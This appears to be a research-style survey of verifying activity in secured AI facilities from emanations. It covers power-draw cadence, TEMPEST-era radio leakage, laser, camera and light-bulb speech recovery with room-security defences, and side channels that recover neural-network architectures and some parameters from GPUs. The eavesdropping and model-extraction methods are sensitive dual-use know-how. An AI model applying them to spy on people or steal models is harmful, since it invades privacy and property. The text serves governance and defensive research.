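# Verifying activity inside secured AI facilities from sound, radio leakage and power draw

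## Sound, radio and power signals that leave a building

An emanation is any signal that a machine, room or building gives off as a by-product, such as sound, vibration, radio waves, a magnetic field, heat, or a change in the power it draws. Armies and intelligence agencies have known for about a century that emanations can reveal what goes on inside, and they have put as much effort into suppressing their own as into collecting other people's. More recently, researchers have studied whether emanations could help check what the computers in a data centre are doing, which will be necessary if governments ever agree to limit the building of large AI systems.

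The operator of a facility makes claims about it, and a verifier checks them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) studies a setting in which the operator declares the work its processors run, and the verifier, who does not trust the declaration, has to make sure they run nothing else. Software readings from the chips are weak evidence for this because, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the operator could replay the readings of a permitted job while running a hidden one. A separate sensor avoids that problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the candidates, which are a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera.

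A side channel is an emanation that lets someone infer something about a computation. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of acoustic leakage by Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, distinguishes it from a covert channel, where an insider deliberately sends information through a medium not designed for communication. The distinction matters when comparing data rates, because a hidden transmitter built for the purpose can carry far more data than an accidental emanation.

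### How the signals arise

Sound is a small, rapid variation in air pressure. Conversation at a metre's distance varies the pressure by about 0.02 pascal, roughly a five-millionth of atmospheric pressure, which is enough to make a window pane or a hanging light bulb vibrate in step with the voice. Such objects are passive structures, meaning they contain no transmitter, but an instrument that tracks their movement from afar can recover some of the sound. Fans, pumps and transformers vibrate more strongly, at frequencies that depend on their rotation speed or on the mains supply, and they pass the vibration to any floor, wall or pipe they touch. A processor also makes noise, because the coils and capacitors that regulate its voltage move very slightly as the current through them changes. People sometimes hear this as a faint whine.

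The same changing currents also produce magnetic fields that rise and fall with them, and if a current changes fast enough, part of the energy travels away as radio waves. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck explained in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) that digital equipment radiates at high frequencies because its circuits jump abruptly between voltage levels, and an abrupt jump contains components of very high frequency. Those components get weaker as the frequency rises, but the circuits also radiate more effectively, so the radiation can stay about level up to several hundred megahertz. Nearby conductors that aren't meant to carry the signal can also pick it up and radiate it. Van Eck's example is the equipment's mains cable.

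Power draw follows the work for a more basic reason, which is that every operation costs energy. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard law for the power of a chip:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

C is the capacitance of the chip's logic (a measure of the charge it must move to change state), α the fraction of it that switches in a given clock cycle, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and P_stat the power the chip draws whether or not it is switching. A busier chip has a higher α and draws more power. Equivalently, power equals energy per operation times operations per second, plus overhead. A meter measures only the total, and energy per operation varies widely. For an older generation of chips, Kimpson and colleagues cite values from 0.03 to 100 picojoules, depending on the number format and on where in the chip the data sit. The same reading can therefore come from a few high-energy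 operations or many low-energy ones.

Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the cooling system carries out of the building. Heat output therefore follows total power draw, but with a delay and less detail. Metal, water and air take time to warm, so a one-second fluctuation in power is mostly smoothed out by the time it reaches a cooling tower.

### From field telephones to laptops

*Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* reports few published cases of anyone gaining a practical advantage from emanations. The most often quoted is from the First World War, when armies ran field telephones on a single wire with the earth as the return path, and the other side listened in through rods in the ground. The modern history begins at Bell's laboratories in the Second World War. The account comes from *TEMPEST*, a declassified US National Security Agency article that Schneier (2009),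 in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes to Jeffrey Friedman and dates to 1972. A Bell researcher testing a device that enciphered teletype messages noticed a spike on an oscilloscope across the lab each time the machine stepped, and found that he could read the message from the spikes. The army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work in the field, so Bell put engineers in a building about 80 feet from the Corps's cipher centre in New York. They recorded for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

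TEMPEST became the US and NATO codename both for this kind of spying and for the standards that protect against it. According to the NSA article, such emissions could be picked up half a mile or more away through the air in some cases, and a mile or more away along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. The article also describes a precursor of today's power measurements, in which the voltage on a rotor cipher machine's power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Sound was less useful, because directional microphones worked at hundreds of feet only if they had a clear path to the machine, and a sheet of paper in between was usually enough to spoil the recording.

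Most of this stayed secret until van Eck showed in 1985 that an ordinary television set, with about $15 of extra electronics, could display the picture from another computer's screen. He got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or about 10 metres if the screen had a metal casing. The 1 kilometre range often attributed to his work is his estimate for a better antenna and choice of frequency. None of the screens he tested exceeded the interference limits proposed at the time, so a machine can satisfy radio regulations and still have its screen read from a distance.

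Code-breakers have also used sound. According to a former officer, British intelligence listened over a telephone line to the rotors of an Egyptian embassy's cipher machine in 1956. Adi Shamir and other cryptographers later recovered a full 4096-bit encryption key from the whine of a laptop within an hour, with a microphone up to 10 metres away. The sound's frequency was thousands of times lower than the processor's clock rate, but they could still recover the key because each bit changed a calculation that the laptop repeated many times.

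### What an AI data centre does all day

AI systems run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with instructions for calculating with them. Training adjusts the parameters, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests.

Training proceeds in steps, and Gargiulo and Kulp divide each step into three phases:

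1. In the forward pass, the model computes its outputs for a batch of examples.
2. In the backward pass, the system works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error.
3. In the optimizer update, it changes the parameters accordingly.

Inference needs only the forward pass. Kimpson describes the two phases of inference as reading the prompt (prefill) and generating the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time (decode). On a single GPU, the optimizer update is the phase that distinguishes training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this update to be limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, which makes it quieter than the rest of the training step. In their recordings, it can appear as a brief, deep dip in power.

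When thousands of GPUs train one model, they have to exchange results after each step of computing before the next can begin, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, a rate called the iteration cadence. Inference has no steady cadence in the model because the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, which keeps changing the work. The modelled data centres are simulated, but the alternation also occurs in real ones, and grid and data-centre operators already treat it as an engineering problem.

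### Noise, decibels and the Shannon–Hartley law

A sensor never receives the signal alone. The signal-to-noise ratio, S/N, is the power of the signal divided by the power of everything else the sensor picks up, and engineers usually give it in decibels:

S/N in dB = 10 log₁₀(S/N)

At 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally strong. Every 10 dB changes their ratio by a factor of ten, so the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise at 20 dB and a hundred times weaker at −20 dB.

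The Shannon–Hartley law turns this ratio into a ceiling on information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies that gets through. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a power cable that passes 10 kHz. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, log₂ 2 = 1, so the cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second. At 20 dB, log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66, so the maximum is about 66,600. At −20 dB it is about 144. Increasing the signal power a hundredfold, from 0 to 20 dB, raises the maximum rate less than sevenfold, whereas doubling the bandwidth at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio doubles the maximum rate.

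A meter that reads a building's power ten times a second has a bandwidth of at most 5 Hz, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB it can capture no more than about 33 bits per second. That is enough to tell whether a training run is under way, but far too little to copy the model. MIRI estimates that copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years even at 5,000 bits per second. The 33-bit limit also assumes that the signal was encoded as efficiently as possible. Accidental emissions are not encoded to carry a message, so they will usually convey much less.

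Recording for longer can make up for some of the noise when a signal repeats. If the repetitions are identical, adding n of them in step improves the signal-to-noise ratio n-fold, so a hundred repetitions gain 20 dB. This helps to detect a training run, which repeats its cycle thousands of times an hour, but not a sentence spoken once in a meeting. The timing of a real run drifts, so simple addition loses some of this gain, and a detector has to track the drift.

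### Near field and far field

Radio waves that have left their source weaken in a simple way: double the distance and the field strength halves. Closer in, the field has a more complicated shape and can fall off much faster. For a source at least about as large as the wavelength, the far field, where the simple rule holds, begins at roughly

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ the wavelength. Take a circuit board 0.3 m across that radiates at 1 GHz, where the wavelength is also 0.3 m. Then R = 2 × 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.6 m, and an antenna in the next room is well inside the far field.

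The formula fails for sources much smaller than the wavelength. For those the boundary lies near λ/2π, and at the 50 Hz of the European mains, with a wavelength of 6,000 km, that is more than 900 km away. Every practical measurement of a power-line field is therefore a near-field measurement. The magnetic field of a compact source such as a coil falls with the cube of the distance there. Moving the sensor from 1 m to 10 m costs 60 dB, against 20 dB for a radio wave in open space. (A long cable's field fades more slowly than a coil's, roughly with the square of the distance when the current goes out and returns in parallel wires.)

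### Four claims and three places for a sensor

An outside observer might hope to confirm any of four things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. A computing facility exists at this place.
2. It is running training, or it is running inference.
3. It is running a particular model.
4. Particular words or data are present inside.

The order follows from how much information each claim needs and how long the observer has to gather it. Whether a building is full of computers is a yes-or-no question whose answer stays the same for months. Whether those computers are running training or inference is also a yes-or-no question, but the answer may change within minutes. Identifying a particular model takes enough detail to distinguish it from every other candidate. Recovering words or data requires a continuous stream, which the observer has only one chance to capture. The ranking holds only for a given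 source and sensor. Bell's engineers read messages from across a street, but they were listening to one loud electromechanical machine, and their opponent had taken no precautions.

The sensor's location matters as much as what it measures. A verifier outside the fence needs no permission and can use a state's own remote monitoring (its national technical means), such as satellites, but the signals have passed through walls and arrive weak and mixed together. At the facility's supply, a meter clamped to an input cable measures the power draw of the entire site, including cooling. Kimpson and colleagues expect meters at this level, or on a single rack of servers, to take about ten readings a second. The verifier would need enough access to install such a meter and protect it from tampering.

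The third position is beside the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp put a loop-shaped probe around the cables that feed one GPU and recorded the magnetic field of the supply current ten million times a second, a million times faster than the facility meter. This method requires physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. The probe also covers only one GPU, in a building that may hold many thousands.

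## Recovering speech from windows, light bulbs and optical fibre

The hardest of the four claims to confirm is that particular words are being spoken inside. It is also a tempting one, because a verifier who overheard staff discussing a secret training run could learn in a minute what they might only suspect after months of power readings. Researchers have recovered speech from cups, crisp bags and light bulbs, but mostly under much easier conditions than a secured laboratory would offer.

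### The Great Seal device and Buran

On 4 August 1945, a Soviet youth organisation gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, a carved wooden replica of the Great Seal of the United States. Hidden inside was a listening device invented by Léon Theremin. According to Crypto Museum's *The Thing*, the device had no power source of its own and worked only when someone outside aimed a strong radio signal at it. Intel Today's *Microwave Spying* (2018) describes it as a tiny membrane connected to a small antenna. Speech moved the membrane, which changed how the device reflected the radio signal, and a receiver outside could turn those changes back into sound. The carving hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the Americans found the device by accident.

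Theremin's other system, Buran, used infrared beams to detect the vibrations that sound causes in window glass (RF Globalnet, 2025). FindLight's *What is a Laser Microphone?* notes that the two systems work in much the same way: a beam from outside illuminates something that moves with the voice, and a detector decodes the result. Unlike the carving, which the Soviets had to get into the residence, the windows that Buran used were already there.

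Unlike a window, which is a passive structure, the Great Seal device was a purpose-built instrument, even though it had no battery. A verifier needs access and deception to plant such an instrument, and a search may find it, which could wreck the agreement the verifier was trying to support. Recovering speech from a window requires neither access nor deception, but the operator can draw the curtains or hold the meeting elsewhere.

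### How far a window moves

Engineers also give the loudness of a sound in decibels, but relative to a fixed pressure p₀ of 20 micropascals, roughly the quietest sound that people can hear:

L = 20 log₁₀(p/p₀)

Conversation at 0.02 pascal therefore has a level of 60 dB, and every additional 20 dB means ten times the pressure.

For a flat panel vibrating well above its lowest resonant frequency, a rough estimate of the movement is

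x = 2p / ((2πf)² m)

where f is the frequency of the sound and m the panel's mass per square metre. The factor of two is there because the pressure roughly doubles at a surface that reflects the sound. A 4 mm glass pane weighs about 10 kg per square metre, so a 500 Hz tone at 60 dB moves it by about 0.4 nanometres, roughly the width of two atoms. A 20 cm concrete wall is nearly fifty times heavier and moves less than 0.01 nanometres. Movement also falls with the square of the frequency, so the high-pitched parts of speech, which include much of what distinguishes one consonant from another, are the first to disappear.

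A laser can measure such movements because the wavelength of light is so short. When the surface moves by x, the light's path to the surface and back changes by 2x, and the phase of the reflected wave shifts by

Δφ = 4πx/λ

A movement of 0.4 nanometres shifts the phase of infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres by about 0.003 radians, or one two-thousandth of a cycle. A laser vibrometer makes an equivalent measurement. It measures the surface's speed from the Doppler shift, the slight change in frequency when light reflects off a moving surface.

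### Laser vibrometers at three metres and at five hundred

UK NACE, the British government's counter-eavesdropping specialists, warn in FCDO Services' *Listening with lasers* (2024) that a laser can pick up conversation in any room with a window from up to 500 metres away. They don't say how loudly people would have to speak or how many of their words the laser would recover.

Walker and Saxena (2022), in *Laser Meager Listener*, tested speech recovery with two commercial laser vibrometers that cost about $28,000 and $47,000. They deliberately made the task easy. The room was quiet, only one voice spoke at a time, the voice was half a metre from the target, and the laser was about 3 metres away, pointing straight at it. The targets were a double-glazed window and cups of water made of paper, plastic and polystyrene foam. After cleaning up the recordings, they played them to native English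 speakers, who wrote down any words they could make out. This produced 97 usable responses.

When a person spoke at normal loudness, which Walker and Saxena put at 40 to 60 dB, the listeners understood nothing from the paper and plastic cups. From the foam cup they got 0.64% of the words on average, and the best listener got 4.9%. From the window they got no words when a loudspeaker played speech at normal loudness, and 0.08% on average when it played above 70 dB. Listeners did best when a loudspeaker played at over 70 dB on the same table as the foam cup, so that the vibrations travelled through the table. This setup resembles a conference phone more than people talking in a room. With the more expensive vibrometer, it let listeners get 18% of the words on average, and one got 65%.

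Listeners often did better at identifying the speaker's sex, with 84% correct for the live voice and the foam cup. Scores across settings ranged from 0 to 100%, but listeners heard only one recording per setting, so a tendency to guess "male" could produce a very high score in one setting and a very low one in another.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 500-metre figure. Walker and Saxena excluded the resources of intelligence agencies from their study, and they mention a device, sold only to governments, that reportedly picks up speech from windows at that distance. Their better vibrometer had a resolution of 0.3 picometres, over a thousand times finer than the 0.4 nanometres estimated above. The window's movement was therefore probably measurable in principle, but other vibrations and measurement noise probably drowned out the speech. Better equipment and processing might recover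 more of it. Still, the 500-metre figure is only a range, and without a word count it is weak evidence of how much speech a verifier could make out.

### Crisp bags and light bulbs

Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) replaced the laser with a high-speed camera in *The Visual Microphone*. The objects they filmed moved by as little as a thousandth of a pixel. Their software estimated the movement at each point in the picture and averaged the estimates, giving more weight to points with strong visual texture. If the errors at N pixels are independent, averaging reduces the error by a factor of √N, or 700 for a picture of 700 by 700 pixels. The real gain is smaller, because plain areas contribute little and neighbouring pixels share some of their noise.

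In the best-known test in "The Visual Microphone", a person spoke near a crisp bag on the floor behind soundproof glass. The researchers filmed the bag from outside and recovered noisy but comprehensible speech from the video. MIT News gives the camera's distance as about 15 feet (4.6 metres). This is better evidence for eavesdropping on live speech than anything in Walker and Saxena's results, although part of the text was "Mary had a little lamb", which many people would recognise from a few syllables. Most of the laboratory tests used a loudspeaker at 80 to 110 dB and a camera no more than 2 metres away. At 110 dB, the sound pressure is over 300 times that of ordinary conversation. A brick filmed as a control gave almost no signal.

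The camera's frame rate limits the frequencies it can recover, because it has to take at least two readings per cycle. At 2,200 frames a second, the rate in most of the speech tests, the limit is 1,100 Hz, whereas a telephone call carries frequencies up to about 3,400 Hz. Processing was also slow, taking two to three hours per video, but *Event2Audio* (2025) repeated the crisp-bag test in real time with an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. Objects also distort sound by responding most strongly at their own resonant frequencies. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) addresses this by measuring a surface at several points and using its natural patterns of vibration to guide the reconstruction.

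Recovering sound from a light bulb takes an even simpler sensor. Sound tilts the bulb by thousandths of a degree, which slightly changes how much light reaches a telescope, and a single light detector records the changes. In the first version of the experiment, the telescope stood 25 metres from a hanging bulb. Schneier (2020), in *Eavesdropping on Sound Using Variations in Light Bulbs*, reports that the music app Shazam recognised a Beatles song from the recovered sound, and that Google's speech recognition transcribed a speech by President Trump.

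In *Lamphone*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues (2022) extended the distance to 35 metres with a desk lamp and speech at 75 dB, which they give as the typical level of a virtual meeting. Neither test came close to the range of hundreds of metres sometimes credited to the method. Nassi and colleagues rate the result as "fair" up to 35 metres with the loudspeaker 25 cm from the bulb, but only up to 15 metres with it 50 cm away. The strong part of the signal ended at about 400 Hz in the first case and 340 Hz in the second. Ignoring echoes, speech from 2 metres away would be about 18 dB weaker at the bulb than the same speech from 25 cm.

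All three groups used an intelligibility score between 0 and 1 that compares the recovered speech with the original. It makes a rough comparison possible:

| Experiment | Sensor distance | Sound source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microphone (Walker and Saxena) | Close | Normal loudness | 0.91 |
| Camera and crisp bag (Davis and colleagues) | Up to 2 m | Loudspeaker, about 95 dB | 0.59–0.77 |
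| Telescope and bulb (Nassi and colleagues) | 15 m | Loudspeaker at 25 cm, 75 dB | 0.52 |
| Telescope and bulb | 35 m | Loudspeaker at 25 cm, 75 dB | 0.45 |
| Laser and foam cup (Walker and Saxena) | 3 m | Loudspeaker on same table, over 70 dB | 0.39 |
| Telescope and bulb | 35 m | Loudspeaker at 50 cm, 75 dB | 0.36 |

Davis and colleagues also pointed a laser vibrometer at the crisp bag while they filmed it. The vibrometer's average score was 0.73 and the camera's was 0.69, so the low score for the foam cup was probably due more to the cup and the loudness of the sound than to lasers in general.

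The laser and foam cup are the only combination in the table for which there is also a count of words understood. At a score of 0.39, listeners understood an average of 9% or 18% of the words, depending on the vibrometer. The light-bulb scores at 35 metres are about the same, given that scores vary with the sentence and the type of noise and small differences mean little. Speech that Nassi and colleagues call fair may therefore be hard to follow for someone who doesn't already know what the speaker is saying. Their long-range test used a single sentence, "We will make America great again!", which most listeners would know.

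### Radar and optical fibre

Every method so far needs a line of sight. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025) gives this as a reason to use radar, since optical sensors don't work through opaque barriers. Millimetre-wave radar can pass through curtains and many thin, non-metallic partitions. However, by the phase formula, at a wavelength of 4 mm the window's 0.4-nanometre movement shifts the phase by only about a millionth of a radian, some 2,600 times less than with the infrared laser. Radar is therefore better suited to things that vibrate strongly, such as a loudspeaker or a telephone, where the earpiece shakes the handset as it plays the other person's voice. A metal-lined room built to contain radio signals would also keep the radar out.

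Ordinary Wi-Fi signals can also reveal sound, but Nassi and colleagues cite experiments that needed sound levels of 95 dB. One recovered the sound of a piano and another classified individual words. Many of the other methods they review use motion sensors, vibration motors or hard disks as microphones. These require first compromising a device near the speaker, so they are more like the Great Seal device than like recovering speech from a window.

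Optical fibre runs from inside a building to the outside even when there are no windows. Vibration slightly stretches and bends the glass, which changes the light passing through it. Engineers already use this effect in buried telecommunications cables to detect digging, passing vehicles and earthquakes. *Sound Reconstruction via Optical Multi-Mode Fiber* (2024) uses it to reconstruct sound with multi-mode fibre, in which light travels along many paths at once. Light from the different paths interferes, so it leaves the fibre as a pattern of bright and dark speckles that shifts when the fibre moves.

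Speech is a much weaker disturbance than any of these. Glass is so stiff that a pressure of 0.02 pascal would shorten 10 metres of bare fibre by only about 2 picometres, roughly two millionths of the wavelength of the light inside it. The fibre would pick up more from a lightweight panel or desk that moved with the voice, but the result would then depend on the cable's installation. The fibre would also pick up footsteps, fans and pumps along its whole length. In a data centre, where cooling equipment runs constantly, this noise would make a conversation much harder to recover.

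### What gets through a wall

Suppose two people talk at 60 dB in a room whose walls reduce the sound by 50 dB. About 10 dB reaches the outside. If the outdoor background is 40 dB, which is fairly quiet, the signal-to-noise ratio right outside the wall is −30 dB, or 0.001. For a bandwidth of 4,000 Hz, the Shannon–Hartley law gives

C = 4,000 × log₂(1 + 0.001) ≈ 6 bits per second

The words alone in speech carry a few tens of bits per second, so no processing could recover a full transcript from that microphone. If the noise at each microphone were independent, it would take about a thousand microphones to bring the speech up to the level of the noise. Recovering speech is even harder farther from the wall.

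The 50 dB reduction applies to the whole wall, including doors and ducts. An open gap covering a thousandth of the wall's area limits the total reduction to about 30 dB, however thick the rest of the wall is. The sound level outside then rises to 30 dB, which is still below the background, but only by a factor of ten in power.

A laser measures the vibration of the window's surface instead of the sound in the air outside. The 60 dB conversation pushes on one side of a single pane, and the 40 dB background pushes on the other. The pane's vibration therefore contains more speech than outdoor noise, by perhaps 20 dB, even if the pane blocks sound well. This makes windows useful to an eavesdropper even though they move very little. Walls made of two separate layers don't have the same weakness, because the inner layer takes most of the vibration.

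The technical specifications for Intelligence Community Directive 705 are the US intelligence community's published standard for rooms that hold classified information. They rate walls by sound transmission class (STC), roughly the number of decibels a wall removes from speech. They call for STC 45 around ordinary secure rooms and STC 50 where people use amplified sound, as in a video conference. At STC 45, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but should not be able to understand it. An STC 50 wall reduces a 75 dB conference call to about 25 dB, which is 15 dB below the outdoor background in the example.

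Where a door, duct or window makes the rating hard to reach, the standard allows loudspeakers or small vibrating devices to add masking noise at the weak point. Masking works against lasers as well as microphones because it shakes the surface itself. If the noise in a window is 10 dB stronger than the speech, a more sensitive laser measures both more accurately, but the speech-to-noise ratio stays at −10 dB. Walker and Saxena also suggest a noise generator inside the room, sound-absorbing materials and closed blinds, although they didn't test any of these.

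The simplest defence is to have no windows. UK NACE considers rooms with windows difficult to secure completely and recommends heavy curtains, offices that other buildings don't overlook, and clear desks, which leave fewer objects for a laser to read. Nassi and colleagues suggest holding sensitive conversations in an inner room. All the optical experiments above fail in such a room because there is no window to aim a camera, laser or telescope at or through. An AI laboratory could follow this advice at modest cost, since it is ordinary practice for government offices.

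### Staged conversation

Suppose that an observer overcomes all this and hears an engineer say that the company has stopped training its largest model. How much should that raise the observer's confidence? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(heard | true) / P(heard | false)

Staff who don't know that anyone is listening would probably make a given statement more often when it is true than when it is false. If they were three times as likely to make it when true, hearing it would triple the observer's odds that it is true. But an operator who suspects that a room is under observation can have people say it whether or not it is true, which brings that ratio towards one. The conversation then provides no evidence either way, however clear the recording. Staging it takes very little effort compared with disguising the power draw of a large data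 centre.

An operator has little reason to stage an admission of cheating, so listening could expose a violation much more easily than it could confirm compliance. Hearing no admission would not show compliance, since a careful operator would discuss a secret project somewhere else. Acting on an admission could reveal how the observer obtained it, and the staff would then stop talking in that room. An agreement also might not permit such recordings.

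Partial recordings are also easy to misread. A ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute contains 1,500 words. An observer would get about ten of them at the average rate for Walker and Saxena's listeners with live speech and a foam cup (0.64%), and about 74, out of context, even at the best listener's rate (4.9%). Losing a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an engineer who mentions "the big run" may mean last year's run, a competitor's, or one that never took place.

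The verification studies introduced earlier look for evidence in the machines rather than in speech. Kimpson, Baker and Graham include a microphone in their list of possible sensors, but they would use it to check on the hardware. Even a complete and sincere conversation reveals only what the speakers believe their computers are doing. Staff may know about one project but not another, or repeat a false description from a manager.

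## Reading a neural network from a graphics processor's radio and magnetic leakage

A graphics processor's radio and magnetic leakage comes from its computation, so it might help to confirm that a facility is running a particular model. Security researchers have mostly studied this leakage as a way to steal models, because companies often keep their designs secret. They can now work out much of a small network's structure from several metres away, but so far only from one consumer graphics card at a time.

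### Why each layer leaves its own pattern

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does one kind of calculation on the output of the layer before. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, a fully connected layer multiplies its whole input by a large table of parameters, and an attention layer, the basis of most language models, compares the pieces of a text with one another. A network's architecture is the number, type, order and size of its layers. A language model and its fine-tuned (further-trained) versions usually have the same architecture but different parameters.

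*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) explains why a network's architecture shows up in a GPU's supply current. The GPU divides each step of the network among its cores and doesn't start the next step until they have all finished. The load drops sharply while they wait, which leaves a dip in the signal between steps. Between dips, the signal's height depends on how heavily the step loads the chip, and its length depends on how much work the step involves. The signal varied with the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not with the particular numbers the GPU was multiplying.

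For example, suppose a fully connected layer multiplies a batch of 64 inputs by a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters. This takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 0.2 milliseconds on a chip that does 10 trillion operations a second. Doubling the table's width and height would quadruple the time. Maia and colleagues' sensor took 47,000 readings a second, so it would take about ten during the smaller layer. The next step might be an activation function, a simple operation on each output that takes only a few microseconds. The sensor could miss it because it could fall between two readings.

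The radio signal has a similar pattern. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, describe how a graphics card's memory clock and voltage regulators radiate continuously, while the traffic between the processor and its memory makes this radiation stronger or weaker. An AM radio station carries a voice in the same way. In simplified form, the signal is

s(t) = c(t) × a(t)

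where c(t) is the steady radio wave and a(t) the activity of the network. Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly so that the card doesn't interfere with other equipment, but this only spreads the signal over a wider band. Xiao and colleagues could detect the same network at frequencies from 5 to 6 GHz.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable of an NVIDIA Titan V GPU. They trained a classifier on the signals from 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. The classifier assigned 96.8% of the readings to the right type of step, and it recovered the complete sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 networks. It also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, such as filter size, with 96 to 97% accuracy.

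The 96.8% is a share of readings, not of layers. About three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which take a long time and are easy to recognise. The classifier identified only 51% of the readings from the sigmoid, a common activation function. A classifier can therefore score well by this measure and still get many short layers wrong.

The observer in the experiment also had the advantages of choosing when the network ran, knowing the size of the input, and having a GPU of the same type to practise on. Distance is a bigger obstacle, because the cable's magnetic field falls with the square of the distance. Moving the sensor from 5 millimetres to 5 metres would weaken the signal by 120 dB.

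### Six metres from one graphics card

Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by recording radio waves, which weaken much more slowly with distance. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. They tested it on five NVIDIA consumer cards released between 2020 and 2023, using 260 architectures absent from the classifier's training data. On average, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of time steps and got 94.0% of the layer settings right.

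The summary of the paper gives these figures next to a working distance of "up to 6 m", but they come from the standard test at 1 metre. Xiao and colleagues used one card, an RTX 3060 Ti, to test most other conditions:

| Condition | Time steps with the right layer type | Layer settings right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, no obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Next room, concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
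| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 m | 42.3% | – |
| Network run with a different software library | 66.9% | 65.3% |

In free space, the signal weakens by only about 3 dB between 5 and 7 metres, but the accuracy fell by half. The system was evidently close to its limit at 5 metres, and a small loss from any other cause might have had the same effect. The wall made little difference, but Xiao and colleagues tested walls and long distances separately, so they did not show that the method works through concrete at 6 metres. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the method worked from over 10 metres.

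They also counted the corrections needed to turn the recovered sequence of layers into the true one. The average was 14 corrections per 100 layers, and the rate for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, was 20. This may be accurate enough for a thief, since four of the recovered image networks performed within about one percentage point of the originals when Xiao and colleagues trained them on the original data. A verifier who wants to know exactly which model is running would need fewer errors, or would have to compare the signal with a recording of a known model.

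A library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow can carry out the same convolution in several ways, each of which produces a different signal. After training on signals from both libraries, the classifier scored at least 95% on either one. But when Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on the other, it averaged 70.5%. The signal therefore depends on the network, software and chip together, and an observer outside the facility may know none of the three.

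Chips from companies other than NVIDIA leak too. NC State University describes an experiment that recovered layer settings from Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip, including for models that were new to the method. There is much less evidence for large language models. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed versions of BERT, an early language model that fits on one card, with about nine corrections per 100 layers. They also recorded more recent types of language model and argue that the method could extend to them, but they left models that run across several GPUs, as all the largest ones do, to future work.

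### Recovering parameters

Parameters are much harder to recover than the architecture. When a chip overwrites a stored number, it uses slightly more energy if more of the bits change, so the signal depends on the values. But these differences are tiny compared with the signal from everything else the chip is doing.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, first measured this effect on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for devices such as robots. They held a probe directly over the exposed chip while it ran a two-layer network, and recovered all 288 parameters of the first layer. They chose the inputs so that only one unknown parameter affected each result, and typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings.

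They then moved to a larger card, an RTX 4090, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They recorded it with an antenna from 25 cm away, and also from 100 cm through glass. The signal revealed some of the model's activity. They could count the tokens, because each one takes one pass through the network, and they could see that larger batches took longer.

The parameters were barely detectable. Horvath and colleagues assumed they knew seven neighbouring parameters and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. They made two million recordings from 100 cm away and averaged them in groups of 500, which reduces random noise by about 27 dB. In the three examples they report, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This is far better than chance, so the signal contains information about the parameters. But an observer who didn't know the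 neighbours might have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) possibilities for every parameter. Horvath and colleagues say that the long-distance method is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

### Processor noise and network cards

Sound also carries some information about the architecture. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) recorded an RTX 2060 Super in a desktop computer, using a microphone that picks up frequencies to 80 kHz, about four times the limit of human hearing. They removed the case's side panel and fixed the card's fan speed so that it wouldn't change with the load.

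From 10 cm away, Arefin and Serwadda's classifier identified which of ten well-known image networks was running in up to 85.5% of recordings, compared with 10% for guessing. From 120 cm, it scored 49% on the same test. The 85.5% came from the best of four sets of images, and the same kind of classifier scored between 60% and 73% on the other three. The choice of images should hardly affect how much work a network does, so much of this spread is probably due to measurement noise. When they trained the classifier on one member of each family of networks and tested it on other members, it picked the right family at most 42% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

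A data hall would be a much worse place to try this, because it contains thousands of fans whose speeds change with the temperature. A microphone inside a server might still be useful, but a current sensor in the same position could measure almost everything the microphone could, and more cleanly.

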